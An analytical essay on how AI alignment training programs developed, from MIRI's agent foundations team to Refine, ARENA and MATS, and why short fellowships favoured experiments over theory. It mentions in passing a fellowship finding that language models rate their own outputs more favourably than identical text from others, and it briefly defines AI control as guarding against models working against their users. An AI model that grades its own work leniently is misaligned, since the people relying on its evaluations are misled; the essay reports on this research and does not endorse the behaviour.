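In the same month that Garrabrant published the exercises, MIRI appealed for software engineers. Agent foundations had been its main focus since 2013, and MIRI (2017) announced that it would explore new research directions while continuing that work. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explained the new directions, made the case for engineers to join, and said MIRI would share less research by default. The researchers hoped to find a new basis for AI that would be easier to align than standard machine learning systems, and this required a lot of software. The secrecy probably also made it harder for outsiders to learn from MIRI's work.

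MIRI aimed to hire ten new research staff by the end of 2019 because its new research directions gained more from a large team and "require skills that are a lot easier to hire for." So MIRI found theorists harder to recruit than engineers, even in a year when more than 170 people applied to its summer program. It did not say whether too few people had the ability or whether training them took too long.

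Agent foundations research continued, but its published results were modest. Garrabrant predicted how much progress MIRI would make in 2018 in each of five areas, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak to modest and 3 modest. Published work fell short of his prediction in three areas and matched it in two, and no area scored above 2. MIRI warned against using these scores to measure its overall progress, because it had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant expected.

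MIRI's hiring drive nearly succeeded. By December 2019 it had eight more researchers than two years earlier and expected a ninth in February, which would bring the research team to 20. Much of the work was in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. The four most recent recruits were two people with software engineering experience, a mathematics student about to graduate, and someone with a degree in physics and philosophy. MIRI planned to add about ten more researchers by the end of 2021. It also planned ten workshops for 2020 and was considering a shorter summer program.

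These plans ended within the next year. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed." Neither Soares nor MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope for it to keep it as their main focus. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, chosen too hard a problem or started from a flawed theory. Progress also seemed too slow given how soon they thought AI might match human abilities. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to different experiments.

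In 2020, MIRI scaled back the engineering-heavy program that began in 2017. It was still pursuing agent foundations, and it considered Garrabrant's new model of agency and Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism its most interesting public work of the year. The decision to scale back therefore did not reflect a judgment against agent foundations, although MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most other alignment research.

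MIRI's review of 2020 mentions neither the summer program nor the workshops. Its staff had left Berkeley for more rural areas in March because of the pandemic, which probably made residential training impractical. After that, MIRI had less reason to recruit. In a January 2024 post on its change of strategy, MIRI wrote that its agent foundations team had stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022 and that it had not tried to expand the team. It often told researchers and engineers who did not fit its unusual research to apply to Redwood Research instead.

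### Refine and PIBBSS

By December 2020, about a year before MATS ran its pilot, MIRI had stopped mentioning the summer program and workshops in its yearly account. The large empirical fellowships did not exist yet, so they could not have drawn applicants away.

Refine came later, when MATS was already running. Adam Shimi ran it in the second half of 2022 at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. Shimi wanted to produce independent researchers with new conceptual agendas, and thought existing programs mainly taught people to work on somebody else's. Refine paid participants about $3,000 a month after tax for three months, plus travel and housing. Applicants completed a work task, and Shimi looked for people who were resourceful, curious about unusual topics and able to keep working on a confusing question without formalizing it too early.

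In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, Shimi argued that a lot of good conceptual work uses only basic mathematics and philosophy. Lack of feedback was a bigger obstacle. Even established researchers got little of it on the Alignment Forum, a research discussion site, and newcomers usually knew no one they could ask.

Five people took part. They were to spend the first month examining the assumptions behind existing approaches to alignment, and the other two coming up with their own ideas, testing them, and keeping or discarding them. The aim was to finish with one idea that deserved six months of funding. They did not have to work on Conjecture's research or on Shimi's.

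Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, which Shimi wrote a few weeks after the program ended, reports that two of the five participants were pursuing their own ideas, though these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth felt they needed more training before doing alignment research. Shimi scored this as zero out of five on the original goal. The participants had also published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all said they would highly recommend the program.

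Shimi blamed some of the failure on recruitment. Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two communities already interested in AI risk, so it was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. Most participants were well suited to independent research, but each needed to improve in some respect, such as generating ideas or coping with the strain of working alone. Shimi also wished the program had included more structured exercises, earlier criticism of the participants' models of alignment and a short overview of current research. Because participants did not start with a detailed understanding of the problem, their mentor had to work hard to connect their ideas to alignment.

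One commenter later thought it harsh to judge Refine only by whether it produced new directions. The commenter argued that even a very good program would rarely do that, and that most successes would be variations on existing approaches. Three months was clearly too short, but a longer program would be demanding to run. The objection seems fair, since five people are too few to tell whether the method works and the results came only weeks after the program ended.

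Shimi had no plans for a second cohort, for reasons other than a lack of money or applicants. Running Refine properly would have taken more effort, and MATS seemed to be expanding conceptual research well and was open to using some of Refine's ideas. Shimi also thought that their own research at Conjecture was more neglected than training. Training new researchers leaves the hardest questions to the next generation, which makes sense if there is plenty of time. Shimi thought time might be short and already had a plan for working on those questions directly. The same reasoning could lead any theorist who expects powerful AI soon to stop teaching.

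A commenter asked whether someone should start a second version of Refine. Shimi answered that MATS would probably not reach people from very different backgrounds, but that PIBBSS might. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) was a fellowship that brought people from other disciplines into alignment research. It had already assembled a more diverse group than Refine, though it too had struggled to recruit from fields far from alignment, such as the social sciences. Shimi said that both MATS and PIBBSS now gave significant time to conceptual alignment. The gap Refine had filled when Shimi conceived it was smaller by the time the program ended.

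### The end of MIRI's agent foundations team

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. They had also found politicians and the public more receptive to warnings about AI than expected, and now hoped for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human systems. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed in a footnote, saying that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. Thiergart wanted more empirical staff, with agent foundations contributing theoretical frameworks that could support regulation.

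The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June. In its June newsletter, MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team but had grown more doubtful that this kind of work would produce significant results soon enough. Senior staff had considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding, under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella. They decided it was better to part ways, and they praised the team's work.

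The table gives MIRI's figures for money and research staff. The amount raised in 2017 is calculated from MIRI's statement that it raised 12 percent less in 2018, and the 2020 total is the sum of the contributions it listed that December.

| Year | Money | Research staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Raised about $5.8 million; budget of $2.1 million | Target of about ten hires over two years |
| 2018 | Raised $5.1 million; spent $3.75 million | Three hires |
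| 2019 | Spent about $6 million | Eight more than two years earlier |
| 2020 | Raised about $6.4 million; spent $7.7 million | Some leave after the 2017 project fails |
| 2022 | Spent $5.4 million | Agent foundations team unchanged |
| 2024 | Projected spending of $5.6 million | Agent foundations team leaves |

MIRI had enough money when it stopped expanding research. In 2017, donors, including some who had profited from a cryptocurrency boom, gave it more than it had expected, and it spent part of the extra on recruitment. It held no formal fundraisers from 2020 to 2024. MIRI (2024) expected to end that year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It could probably have kept paying a small team of theorists, but its leaders no longer believed the work would help in time.

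The theorists had less security. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August 2024 that he had been out of work for a little over a month. The decision about the team's future, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. He had not yet secured funding and had opened a Patreon account so that supporters could pay him directly.

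No institution took over the whole team. In a comment on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, someone helping former members look for support said their biggest problem was the lack of a new home. Several former members had sought money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a past MIRI donor, through a new group called the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), but received relatively little. AFFINE later held a residential seminar on the fundamental difficulties of alignment. Participants did much of the teaching by tutoring one another, and could ask mentors for individual conversations about how to do research.

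## Why short courses and fellowships suited experimental work

Refine gave five people three months to find new research directions, and by its founder's count none of them did. Most courses and fellowships for experimenters were no longer than that, but their participants could usually leave with working code or a result to present. This could happen even if the organizers did not dislike theory, because a program of a few weeks needs problems that a beginner can start quickly, check without much help and finish on time. Small experiments meet these requirements more often than open theoretical questions do.

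### Ten weeks on an experiment and on a theoretical question

Since 2022, the main part of MATS has lasted between 8 and 12 weeks. The table shows how two hypothetical newcomers might spend ten weeks there. One runs an experiment similar to a project in MATS (2025), a list of projects from that summer's program. In that project, Dipika Khullar and Jack Hopkins found that language models rated their own outputs 12 percent more favorably than identical text from other sources. The other newcomer, a theorist, works on Abram Demski's question of when one process should trust another.

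| Weeks | Experiment: do models judge their own work too kindly? | Theory: when should process A let process B decide? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Read related papers, get access to a model, write a prompt that asks it to rate answers | Read earlier work on trust, choose a definition |
| 3–4 | Have the model rate 200 answers twice, labeled first as its own and then as someone else's; fix a labeling bug | Prove that A loses nothing by letting B decide on bets about one claim |
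| 5–6 | Repeat the test on five more models | Find a bet on two claims that breaks the result |
| 7–8 | Check whether length or style explains the difference | Strengthen the definition and repair the proof |
| 9–10 | Write a paper and share the code | Discover that the new definition excludes many of the reasoners in question |

The theorist starts with deference as defined earlier: when A learns B's probability for a claim X, A adopts it. Suppose B has to choose among bets on X. Once A learns B's probability, they agree on how likely X is, and so on which bet is best. By the fourth week, a newcomer could prove from this that A expects to do at least as well by letting B choose as by picking a bet in advance.

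The result fails for bets on two claims at once. Suppose B gives X and Y a probability of 1/2 each, and A defers to B about both. B believes that X and Y are either both true or both false, so B gives "X and Y" a probability of 1/2. A believes they are independent and gives it 1/4. A ticket that costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if both are true is worth 50 cents to B but only 25 cents to A. If A lets B decide, B buys the ticket and A expects to lose 15 cents.

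The natural fix is to make A adopt all of B's probabilities together, so that P_A(Z | P_B = q) = q(Z) for every claim Z, where q is a complete set of probabilities that B might hold. The theorem then holds, but Z can be the claim "B's probabilities are q." Once A learns this, A gives it probability 1, so q must too. A can therefore defer only to a B that is certain of its own probabilities, and reasoners with limited computing time are often uncertain of theirs.

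Philosophers of probability have known about this problem for decades, and an experienced supervisor might have mentioned it in the first week. A newcomer without one could spend the whole program rediscovering it. MATS fellows traditionally submit a research plan about halfway through. That timing suits the experimenter, who already has a measured difference to build on, better than the theorist, whose theorem is about to fail.

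Experiments fit short programs somewhat less well than the timetable suggests. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reviewed the winter 2023–24 MATS program and found that far fewer mentors than expected thought it had advanced their own research agendas. They attributed this mainly to first-time mentors who had hoped for more than was possible in ten weeks. Papers also tend to appear after the main program. MATS (2026) analyzed an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025. Of the 33 respondents whose latest program was the eighth, held that summer, or its extension, 12 had published something, compared with 27 of another 33 from the fifth and sixth programs. The survey probably overrepresents successful alumni, but the difference suggests that many experimenters also needed months after the main program to publish.

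Some theory projects are easier to finish on time. In one stream listed by MATS, researchers study how an AI system could prove that its answers are correct. They use established tools from complexity theory, test their intuitions on very small models, and often publish a theorem and an experiment in the same paper. A fellow in this stream could have an experimental result to report even if a proof took longer than the fellowship.

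### What the courses taught

Many newcomers took a course before they applied for a fellowship. One of the first courses to teach engineering for alignment was the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), run by Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong. Their announcement, *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (2021), offered about 20 people three weeks of training in modern machine-learning engineering, but 28 took part in January 2022.

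For the second round that August, Redwood Research wanted strong programmers who knew roughly a year's worth of university applied math, including eigenvalues and basic vector calculus. Participants would spend about eight hours a day programming in pairs. In the first week of the original course, students built an image-recognition network and a simple copy of part of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. They rebuilt the language models BERT and GPT-2 in the second week and studied reinforcement learning and interpretability in the third.

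The BERT exercise shows why this material suits a short course. A participant writes the code for the network, then loads the weights, the numbers that the original developers obtained by training it. If the code is correct, its outputs match the original's. Otherwise, the participant can compare the two networks layer by layer to find where the outputs first differ. Someone working through Scott Garrabrant's fixed-point exercises has no original to compare their work with.

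Buck Shlegeris designed the curriculum for Redwood Research's course with Ned Ruggeri of the coding school App Academy. He preferred small exercises to reading papers or reproducing them in full because exercises gave much faster feedback. The only topic from theoretical alignment was an optional day on eliciting latent knowledge, the Alignment Research Center's problem of how to get a model to report what it knows. Several participants were surprised by how little of the main course was about alignment. Shlegeris thought people could learn to work with models first and apply the skills to alignment later, and he recommended the course to future theorists too. Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first round. It planned about 40 places for the second round and later had no plans for a third.

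ARENA adapted much of this material. Its first round had five full-time participants. The second, in London in 2023, lasted six weeks and covered neural networks, transformers (the design behind most language models), interpretability, reinforcement learning and training at scale, followed by an independent project. Afterward, ARENA said interpretability had taken up so much of the time spent on alignment because it offers good feedback and many open problems, and because beginners can start without much background knowledge or computing power. ARENA also thought interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because courses like its own had produced so much teaching material. Each round made the subject easier to teach and learn, whether or not anyone had decided that the field needed more of it.

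Recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic contacted ARENA right after that round about promising participants, and OpenAI hired one for a team that evaluates dangerous capabilities. Another participant expected to take a job making AI more capable, because there was so little money for alignment work. ARENA had taught skills that employers would pay for in both kinds of work.

Agent foundations was not part of the main curriculum at MLAB or the 2023 ARENA course, and ARENA's later changes were to its experimental material. It dropped training at scale as a separate chapter and added one on evaluating language models. By the summer of 2026, it also had new lessons on several interpretability methods and on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. Enrollment stayed small, with 27 participants in the autumn of 2025 and 29 the following winter.

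In the larger AGI Safety Fundamentals course, which BlueDot Impact now runs, participants read a set curriculum, discussed it in groups and could finish with a project. By 2024, 123 people from the 2022 alignment course were working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when it began. They made up 37 percent of the cohort, which implies that about 330 people took the course. MATS expected applicants to know about as much as someone who had completed it, whichever kind of research they wanted to do.

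The next step was harder for theorists. An earlier version of the MATS theory page lists a stream that applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, to AI safety. The mentors want applicants for its more experimental projects to have engineering skills at about ARENA's level and some research experience, which can come from another field. For the more theoretical projects, they want research experience in a subject such as mathematics or theoretical physics. A programmer could learn the engineering skills in five or six weeks, but gaining research experience in mathematics usually takes years.

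### How MATS changed

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) started MATS in late 2021 to increase the number of people working on alignment theory. Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI intern, supervised everyone in the six-week trial. For their final task, participants each explained and expanded on an existing piece of research, usually an Alignment Forum post. SERI expected 10 to 15 of these pieces. Developing a new theory would have taken longer, and even a program devoted to theory needed a task that beginners could finish in a few weeks.

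Hubinger, John Wentworth, Stuart Armstrong and three others were the mentors for summer 2022. Participants read part-time for four weeks, worked on a trial project with their mentor for two weeks, then did research in Berkeley for eight weeks. SERI (2022) still described the goal as learning to do "alignment theory research" and thought working one-to-one with a mentor was the fastest way to learn it. Participants would usually start on their mentor's agenda and develop their own later. By the following winter, SERI listed 17 mentors, including the agent foundations researchers Nate Soares and Vanessa Kosoy and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda.

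The program then grew quickly, from 63 fellows in winter 2023–24 to 98 in summer 2025, when 57 mentors took part. By the time applications opened for summer 2026, MATS had trained 446 fellows over four years. MATS (2026) announced its first autumn program as part of a move to three programs a year, with new tracks in biosecurity and in founding organizations.

MATS's name changed more slowly than its focus. The original ML Alignment Theory Scholars had become ML Alignment & Theory Scholars by early 2024, which separated theory from alignment. Ha (2025), an operations generalist at MATS, still used that version in an email that November. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the letters now stand for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. Theory remains one of seven tracks, but it had stopped being the program's main focus long before this change.

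Interpretability dominated for a time, featuring in 52 percent of the fellows' final presentations in winter 2023–24 and filling the whole first day of the two-day symposium. Mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out the computations inside a network, accounted for 37 percent of talks. The subject suited the schedule. Nanda's fellows, 10 of the 63, had already taken a month-long online course that ended with a short research sprint in pairs, and the successful pairs arrived in Berkeley with a project under way.

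MATS thought it had too much mechanistic interpretability. Rocket and colleagues reported that it planned to reduce that share and increase evaluations, control and scalable oversight (the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves). They did not mention increasing theory. The three areas MATS planned to expand are largely experimental, and a fellow can begin work in them with an existing model.

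The list of summer 2025 posters suggests that the plan worked. Excluding governance and security, it has 55 posters: only 11 under interpretability, 14 under evaluations, 21 under oversight and control, and nine under agency. Agency includes most of the theory, but about four of its nine posters describe experiments on language models. Talks and posters are not strictly comparable, and MATS may have drawn its categories differently in the two years. Still, most of interpretability's lost share seems to have gone to other experimental work.

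Other programs had similar constraints. SPAR is remote, pays no stipend and lets people take part alongside a job or a degree. Part-time participants have even fewer hours to discover that a definition does not work. SPAR accepted about 300 people in a 2025 round, roughly three times as many as MATS. LASR Labs in London and the Anthropic Fellows Program also run for months rather than years and steer participants toward a paper. ARENA (2025) lists both LASR and MATS among the places its alumni went next, so one engineering course could prepare a person for several fellowships.

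### The pressure to show results

At the end of the winter 2023–24 MATS program, over 60 percent of fellows said their publication record was an obstacle to a successful career in AI safety. It was the most common obstacle, though fewer fellows named it than at the start. MATS thought the fellows had concentrated on a publishable project instead of repeatedly changing direction or doing work that could not be published. This was sensible for people who needed jobs. But a theorist may have to change direction several times before finding a good definition, and the abandoned versions are hard to publish.

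The program's milestones also favored experimental work. Halfway through, each fellow submitted a research plan that described a risk from AI, explained how research could reduce it and set out a project with specific, measurable goals. A theorist could write such a plan, but would find it harder to promise a particular result by a particular date. MATS alumni marked the plans out of 100, with 40 points for the planned activities and outputs. The marks sometimes influenced who got an extension, and many fellows reused their plans when applying for grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many independent researchers, funded 30 of the 42 fellows who applied.

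Deadlines also left less time for reading and discussion. Earlier fellows had prepared for their research with Alignment 201, a follow-up to the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. In winter 2023–24, MATS replaced it with seven weekly discussions of questions such as how hard alignment is and which research deserves priority. The median fellow attended four, and 51 percent would have preferred fewer. One fellow said it became much harder to give up half a day for them as deadlines approached. MATS decided to make the discussions opt-in for future fellows. They covered strategy rather than theory, and some fellows found them too basic, but they were one of the few scheduled times to think beyond a project.

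The effect on careers is less clear. MATS (2024) surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 replied (46 percent). Of these, 49 percent were working or interning in alignment and 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. 68 percent had published alignment research during or after the program, most often as a LessWrong post. Theorists can write forum posts as easily as experimenters can, so the need to publish did not in itself exclude theory. When MATS asked alumni how it had helped them get through job interviews, 49 percent mentioned skills and 38 percent mentioned credentials that employers could easily recognize.

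The 2025 survey had a similar result. Better research or technical skills were the most common benefit, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé with 30, professional connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. Despite these counts, the accompanying analysis concluded that connections and credentials mattered more than skills. Neither survey separates theorists from experimenters, so the results don't show whether theorists had more trouble finding work.

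MATS has its own reasons to want visible results. It advertises more than 215 publications and 17,000 citations on its website. Theory can earn citations too, but only a small number of researchers might cite a paper on agent foundations.

Richard Ngo, a MATS mentor, argued in an online discussion in late 2025 that even if mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking carefully, the fellows' careers benefit most from projects that other people can easily understand and assess. Ngo found most of the projects at a recent MATS poster session fairly shallow, but acknowledged that deep scientific work is hard to complete in three months. One exception was a fellow named Tom Ringstrom's work on an alternative to the usual way that AI agents plan. Ngo admired its rigor but thought its core assumptions were wrong.

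By contrast, during an internship with the researcher Owain Evans in 2017, Ngo spent three months mostly thinking about AI safety and wrote some blog posts. Ngo believed this had encouraged deeper thinking later, but was unsure how much. For a recent group of fellows, Ngo therefore chose people who seemed happy to think for the whole program without feeling they had to produce something. An applicant with no technical background replied that they had looked for a mentor who would let them think, write and be challenged until they had an idea worth pursuing, but that most mentors seemed to want help testing a specific hypothesis. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that some people wanted a slower program and had trouble finding a place in one.

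Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, doubted that competition for extensions still put much pressure on fellows, because the previous program had accepted 75 percent of its fellows into a six-month extension. In winter 2023–24, the share was 57 percent: 50 of the 63 fellows applied and MATS accepted 36. MATS found that three quarters of those 36 published results, counting forum posts and code as well as papers.

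An extension can give a theorist most of a year, which is a strong answer to the objection that ten weeks is too short. MATS's 2024 decision to treat Connectors more like researchers in residence than bootcamp students also helps, at least for fellows who arrive with an idea to develop. But fellows still need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement to get an extension. A mentor who knows the theory can recognize that a failed definition was worth trying, while someone else may think the ten weeks were wasted.

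Longer programs for fewer people would have conflicted with MATS's aim. In a 2023 reply to readers, MATS said that since the summer of 2022 it had tried to get as many people working on AI safety in parallel as the supply of mentors and talent sensibly allowed. It thought more careful research, with each step building on the last, would be wiser if advanced AI were further away, but its managers already expected it fairly soon.

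## Who became a mentor and who chose them

The people who chose MATS's mentors also decided which subjects fellows could work on. MATS accepted everyone who applied to mentor in summer 2022, but two years later it turned away more than half. For the winter 2024–25 program, 87 people applied to mentor and wanted a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take 80 fellows.

### How MATS chose mentors

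For winter 2023–24, prospective mentors filled in a form and MATS's executive team decided whom to accept. According to Rocket and colleagues, the team considered how much the research might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and the applicant's experience in research and mentoring. Some other criteria could have helped an unusual theorist. The team asked whether an agenda might open up a new direction if the field needed one, and whether universities or employers already supplied the mentor with junior researchers. It also considered MATS's own influence. MATS had about 60 fellows when the field had about 500 technical researchers, so it could unintentionally change the whole field by backing too many mentors with one style of research.

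MATS staff were not experts in every branch of AI safety, and for winter 2024–25 they asked advisors to rate the applicants. They listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. The 12 came from safety nonprofits, safety teams at scaling labs, policy think tanks and grantmaking organizations.

Applicants described their field, their experience, the projects they might supervise and the number of fellows they expected to take. Advisors could rate each applicant from 1 to 10, suggest a minimum and an ideal number of fellows, say how confident they were and declare any conflict of interest. Most advisors concentrated on applicants in areas they knew. The median applicant had four reviews, and everyone had at least three except one late applicant, who had one.

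MATS relied mainly on the average ratings and the suggested numbers of fellows, and took confidence and conflicts of interest into account. It generally accepted applicants with an average of 7 or more. It also accepted some with averages between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it thought the panel might have biases. In neglected areas, it paid special attention to ratings from advisors who specialized in them.

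MATS then used the advisors' ratings and recommendations to decide how many fellows to offer each mentor. For returning mentors, it also used feedback from their previous fellows and from MATS research managers. Some mentors took fewer fellows than they were offered, so MATS gave more to others and accepted extra mentors from a waiting list. It also made room for one very prominent researcher who had come forward late. The program ended up with 77 fellows, three fewer than planned.

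MATS staff choose advisors, who choose mentors, who choose fellows, who often choose their own projects. MATS calls this a "chain of trust." Funders also have some influence, since Rocket and colleagues wrote that the funding available to a program depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about its mentors.

### Who the advisors were

Most of the 12 advisors worked in several fields. Six worked on interpretability and six on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Five worked on evaluations or demonstrations of alignment problems, five on governance or security, and three on scalable oversight. Another three worked on cooperative AI (how AI systems can work together), value alignment or agent foundations, but only one of them worked on agent foundations.

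An agent foundations researcher who applied on time therefore had at least two reviewers from outside the field, while an interpretability researcher could have had three or more reviewers who all worked in theirs. Suppose the specialist gave the agent foundations applicant an 8, and two advisors who mostly ran experiments gave a 6 and a 5. The average would be 6.3, so the applicant would need one of the places that MATS used to add variety. The special attention MATS gave to specialists' opinions might have got the theorist in, but the decision would have depended heavily on the panel's only specialist.

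MATS at first kept its advisors' names private so that they could be frank, as in anonymous peer review. One reader objected that outsiders couldn't judge whether to trust the panel from only the number of advisors in each field, and suggested letting advisors choose whether to be named. MATS later named 10 of the 12.

In November 2024, the MATS homepage listed five of those ten as mentors in the program they advised on. Ethan Perez and Buck Shlegeris mentored in oversight and control, Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey in interpretability, and Marius Hobbhahn in evaluations. None of the ten mentored in the agency track, which contained most of the theory. MATS did not count advisors' ratings of themselves, but the advisors still rated other people who wanted places in the same program.

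### What happened in each track

The table shows MATS's figures for winter 2024–25. The acceptance rates are calculated from them.

| Track | Applicants | Accepted mentors | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
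| Total | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 |

The tracks add up to 86 applicants, one fewer than the total MATS reported.

MATS accepted agency applicants at about the same rate as everyone else. It took six, and its overall rate of 44 percent would have given six or seven. Interpretability researchers had the lowest acceptance rate, although half of the advisors worked on interpretability. MATS had already decided that it had too much interpretability work, which may explain the low rate better than the advisors' ratings do. Control and evaluations, which MATS wanted to expand, had the highest rates, but they were also well represented on the panel. These figures cannot be used to separate the advisors' preferences from MATS's own plans, but they do not suggest that having few theorists on the panel kept out agency applicants as a group.

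Agency's share fell slightly at each step, from 17 percent of applicants to 16 percent of mentors and 13 percent of fellows. Agency mentors had an average of 1.7 fellows each, while interpretability mentors had 2.6. Some of this difference may be because mentors turned down extra fellows, but MATS did not say which mentors did so.

Agent foundations was only one part of the agency track. MATS defined agency as modeling optimal agents, their interactions, and how some can be aligned with others. In practice the track also included cooperative AI, value learning (how a machine can work out what people want), and shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent many motives that depend on the situation rather than one overall goal.

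Several of the six agency mentors did mostly experimental work. Alex Turner and Alex Cloud led Team Shard. Turner's list of the group's research includes ways to steer a language model by changing its internal activity. Fellows who joined the group that winter worked on unlearning, the removal of unwanted abilities from a trained model. Andreea Bobu and Andi Peng led another stream, on AI agents that learn to do tasks for, with and around people. MATS's *AI Agency* describes Peng's research as mainly about how robots and other agents can learn good representations and people's preferences.

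The remaining two mentors were Max Kleiman-Weiner and Michael Cohen. Vanessa Kosoy, the only mentor on an earlier MATS page called *Agent foundations*, was not on the list. Far fewer than ten fellows can have worked on agent foundations that winter, and possibly none did. MATS turned down nine agency applicants but did not say how many wanted to supervise agent foundations, so its figures do not show whether it rejected any qualified mentors in that area.

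### Willing mentors, free time and funded places

When people say that AI safety has too few mentors, they may mean that hardly anyone wants to supervise newcomers, that willing supervisors have too little time, or that nobody will pay for more fellows. These problems need different solutions, and MATS faced some more than others.

MATS received 87 mentor applications for winter 2024–25 and 115 for summer 2025. The share it accepted fell from 100 percent in summer 2022 to 44 percent for winter 2024–25 and 27 percent for winter 2026. The program was very small in summer 2022, with only seven mentors and 31 fellows according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. One reader of MATS's account was surprised that 87 people had applied, because they had assumed that senior researchers were too busy to supervise anyone.

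MATS finished three fellows short of its target even though it had a waiting list and had turned away about half of the people who applied to be mentors. The advisors may have considered many applicants too inexperienced, or thought their research unlikely to help. MATS didn't publish its ratings of applicants, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those it rejected would have made good mentors in a larger program.

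In a survey from winter 2023–24, 74 percent of the program's mentors who responded said mentoring took time away from projects they would otherwise have been doing. Taking on one more fellow would have slowed the projects of 95 percent of mentors and left 20 percent with less time for their other fellows. Fellows reported a median of two hours a week of communication with their mentor, and an average of three.

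MATS's research managers helped mentors make better use of their time by noticing problems early and reporting back to the mentors who wanted updates. In a survey, 57 percent of mentors said they would probably not have found time to give this help themselves. The median mentor estimated that the managers had saved them four working hours over the program.

Money limited the program that winter more than mentor time did, although MATS described mentor time as its limiting constraint. Most mentors got fewer fellows than they were prepared to take because MATS could not afford more. It had cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, partly because many former fellows had said in a survey that they would have come for less. Rocket and colleagues estimated that the cut paid for about 18 extra fellows, more than a quarter of the 63 who took part. MATS could not have added them if its mentors had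 already been full.

### The same limits for theorists

Outside MATS, two people who wanted to supervise theorists had trouble funding it. *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (Kosoy, 2025) describes a plan to take two to four people for three months, with a stipend, weekly video calls and a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. Kosoy would have done most of the mentoring. The program did not go ahead that year for lack of funding. Money may not have been the only difficulty, since Kosoy had also described interest as modest and asked potential applicants what was putting them off.

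Alex Altair had more success with a small fellowship at Dovetail, an agent foundations group. Altair received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three. A fourth fellow came from an earlier project. A $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund covered the fellowship, and by mid-February about $24,000 of it had gone to wages of $25 an hour. In *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair called the applicants impressively good and wished there were more money to give out.

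Even a willing mentor with a grant could supervise only a few theorists, and not always the strongest ones. Altair's fellows spent most of the first three months catching up on existing ideas, and the group published explanations and a few small results but no papers. Altair extended the fellowship by four months, hoping to get further. Each fellow had a different project, and Altair could not keep up with the technical details of all four. Some of the people Altair turned down were already too advanced in mathematics for Altair to help.

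Some experimental mentors could supervise more people in the same amount of time. Nanda, in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, planned to take about eight fellows, have them write papers in pairs and meet each pair for an hour and a half a week, which comes to six hours of meetings for eight people. Abram Demski's agent foundations stream in summer 2026 offered each fellow an hour alone with the mentor each week, plus a two-hour group meeting, so four fellows would take up the same six hours. Theorists can share projects too, and Altair thought in retrospect that some of the Dovetail fellows would have been just as happy to do so. But two beginners can easily divide an experiment between them, while two people struggling with the same definition may both need the mentor's help.

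### How fellows became mentors

Fellowships can increase the supply of mentors by training them. At least five of the 34 mentors on MATS's winter 2024–25 list had been MATS fellows. Cloud made the move fastest, joining Turner's group as a fellow in summer 2024 and returning that winter as a co-mentor. Nina Panickssery was a fellow under Evan Hubinger in summer 2023 and wrote a paper on steering a language model's behavior. Panickssery then joined Anthropic and, according to MATS, has since mentored several groups of fellows.

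Hobbhahn worked with Hubinger as a fellow in the winter of 2022–23, then founded the safety organization Apollo Research and credited MATS with bringing its founders together. By winter 2024–25, Hobbhahn was both a mentor in evaluations and an advisor whose ratings of other mentors helped determine whose research the next fellows could join.

One mentor can quickly add researchers to a field. By the summer of 2025, Nanda had supervised 50 junior researchers in three years. Seven were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two were running research teams at the UK AI Security Institute. One of the seven, Arthur Conmy, led a team under Nanda at Google DeepMind. Conmy was himself listed as a mentor for winter 2024–25 and, as MATS's *Arthur Conmy* notes, later moved to Anthropic. For summer 2026, he also planned to interview people who had done Nanda's trial research sprint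 but whom Nanda could not take.

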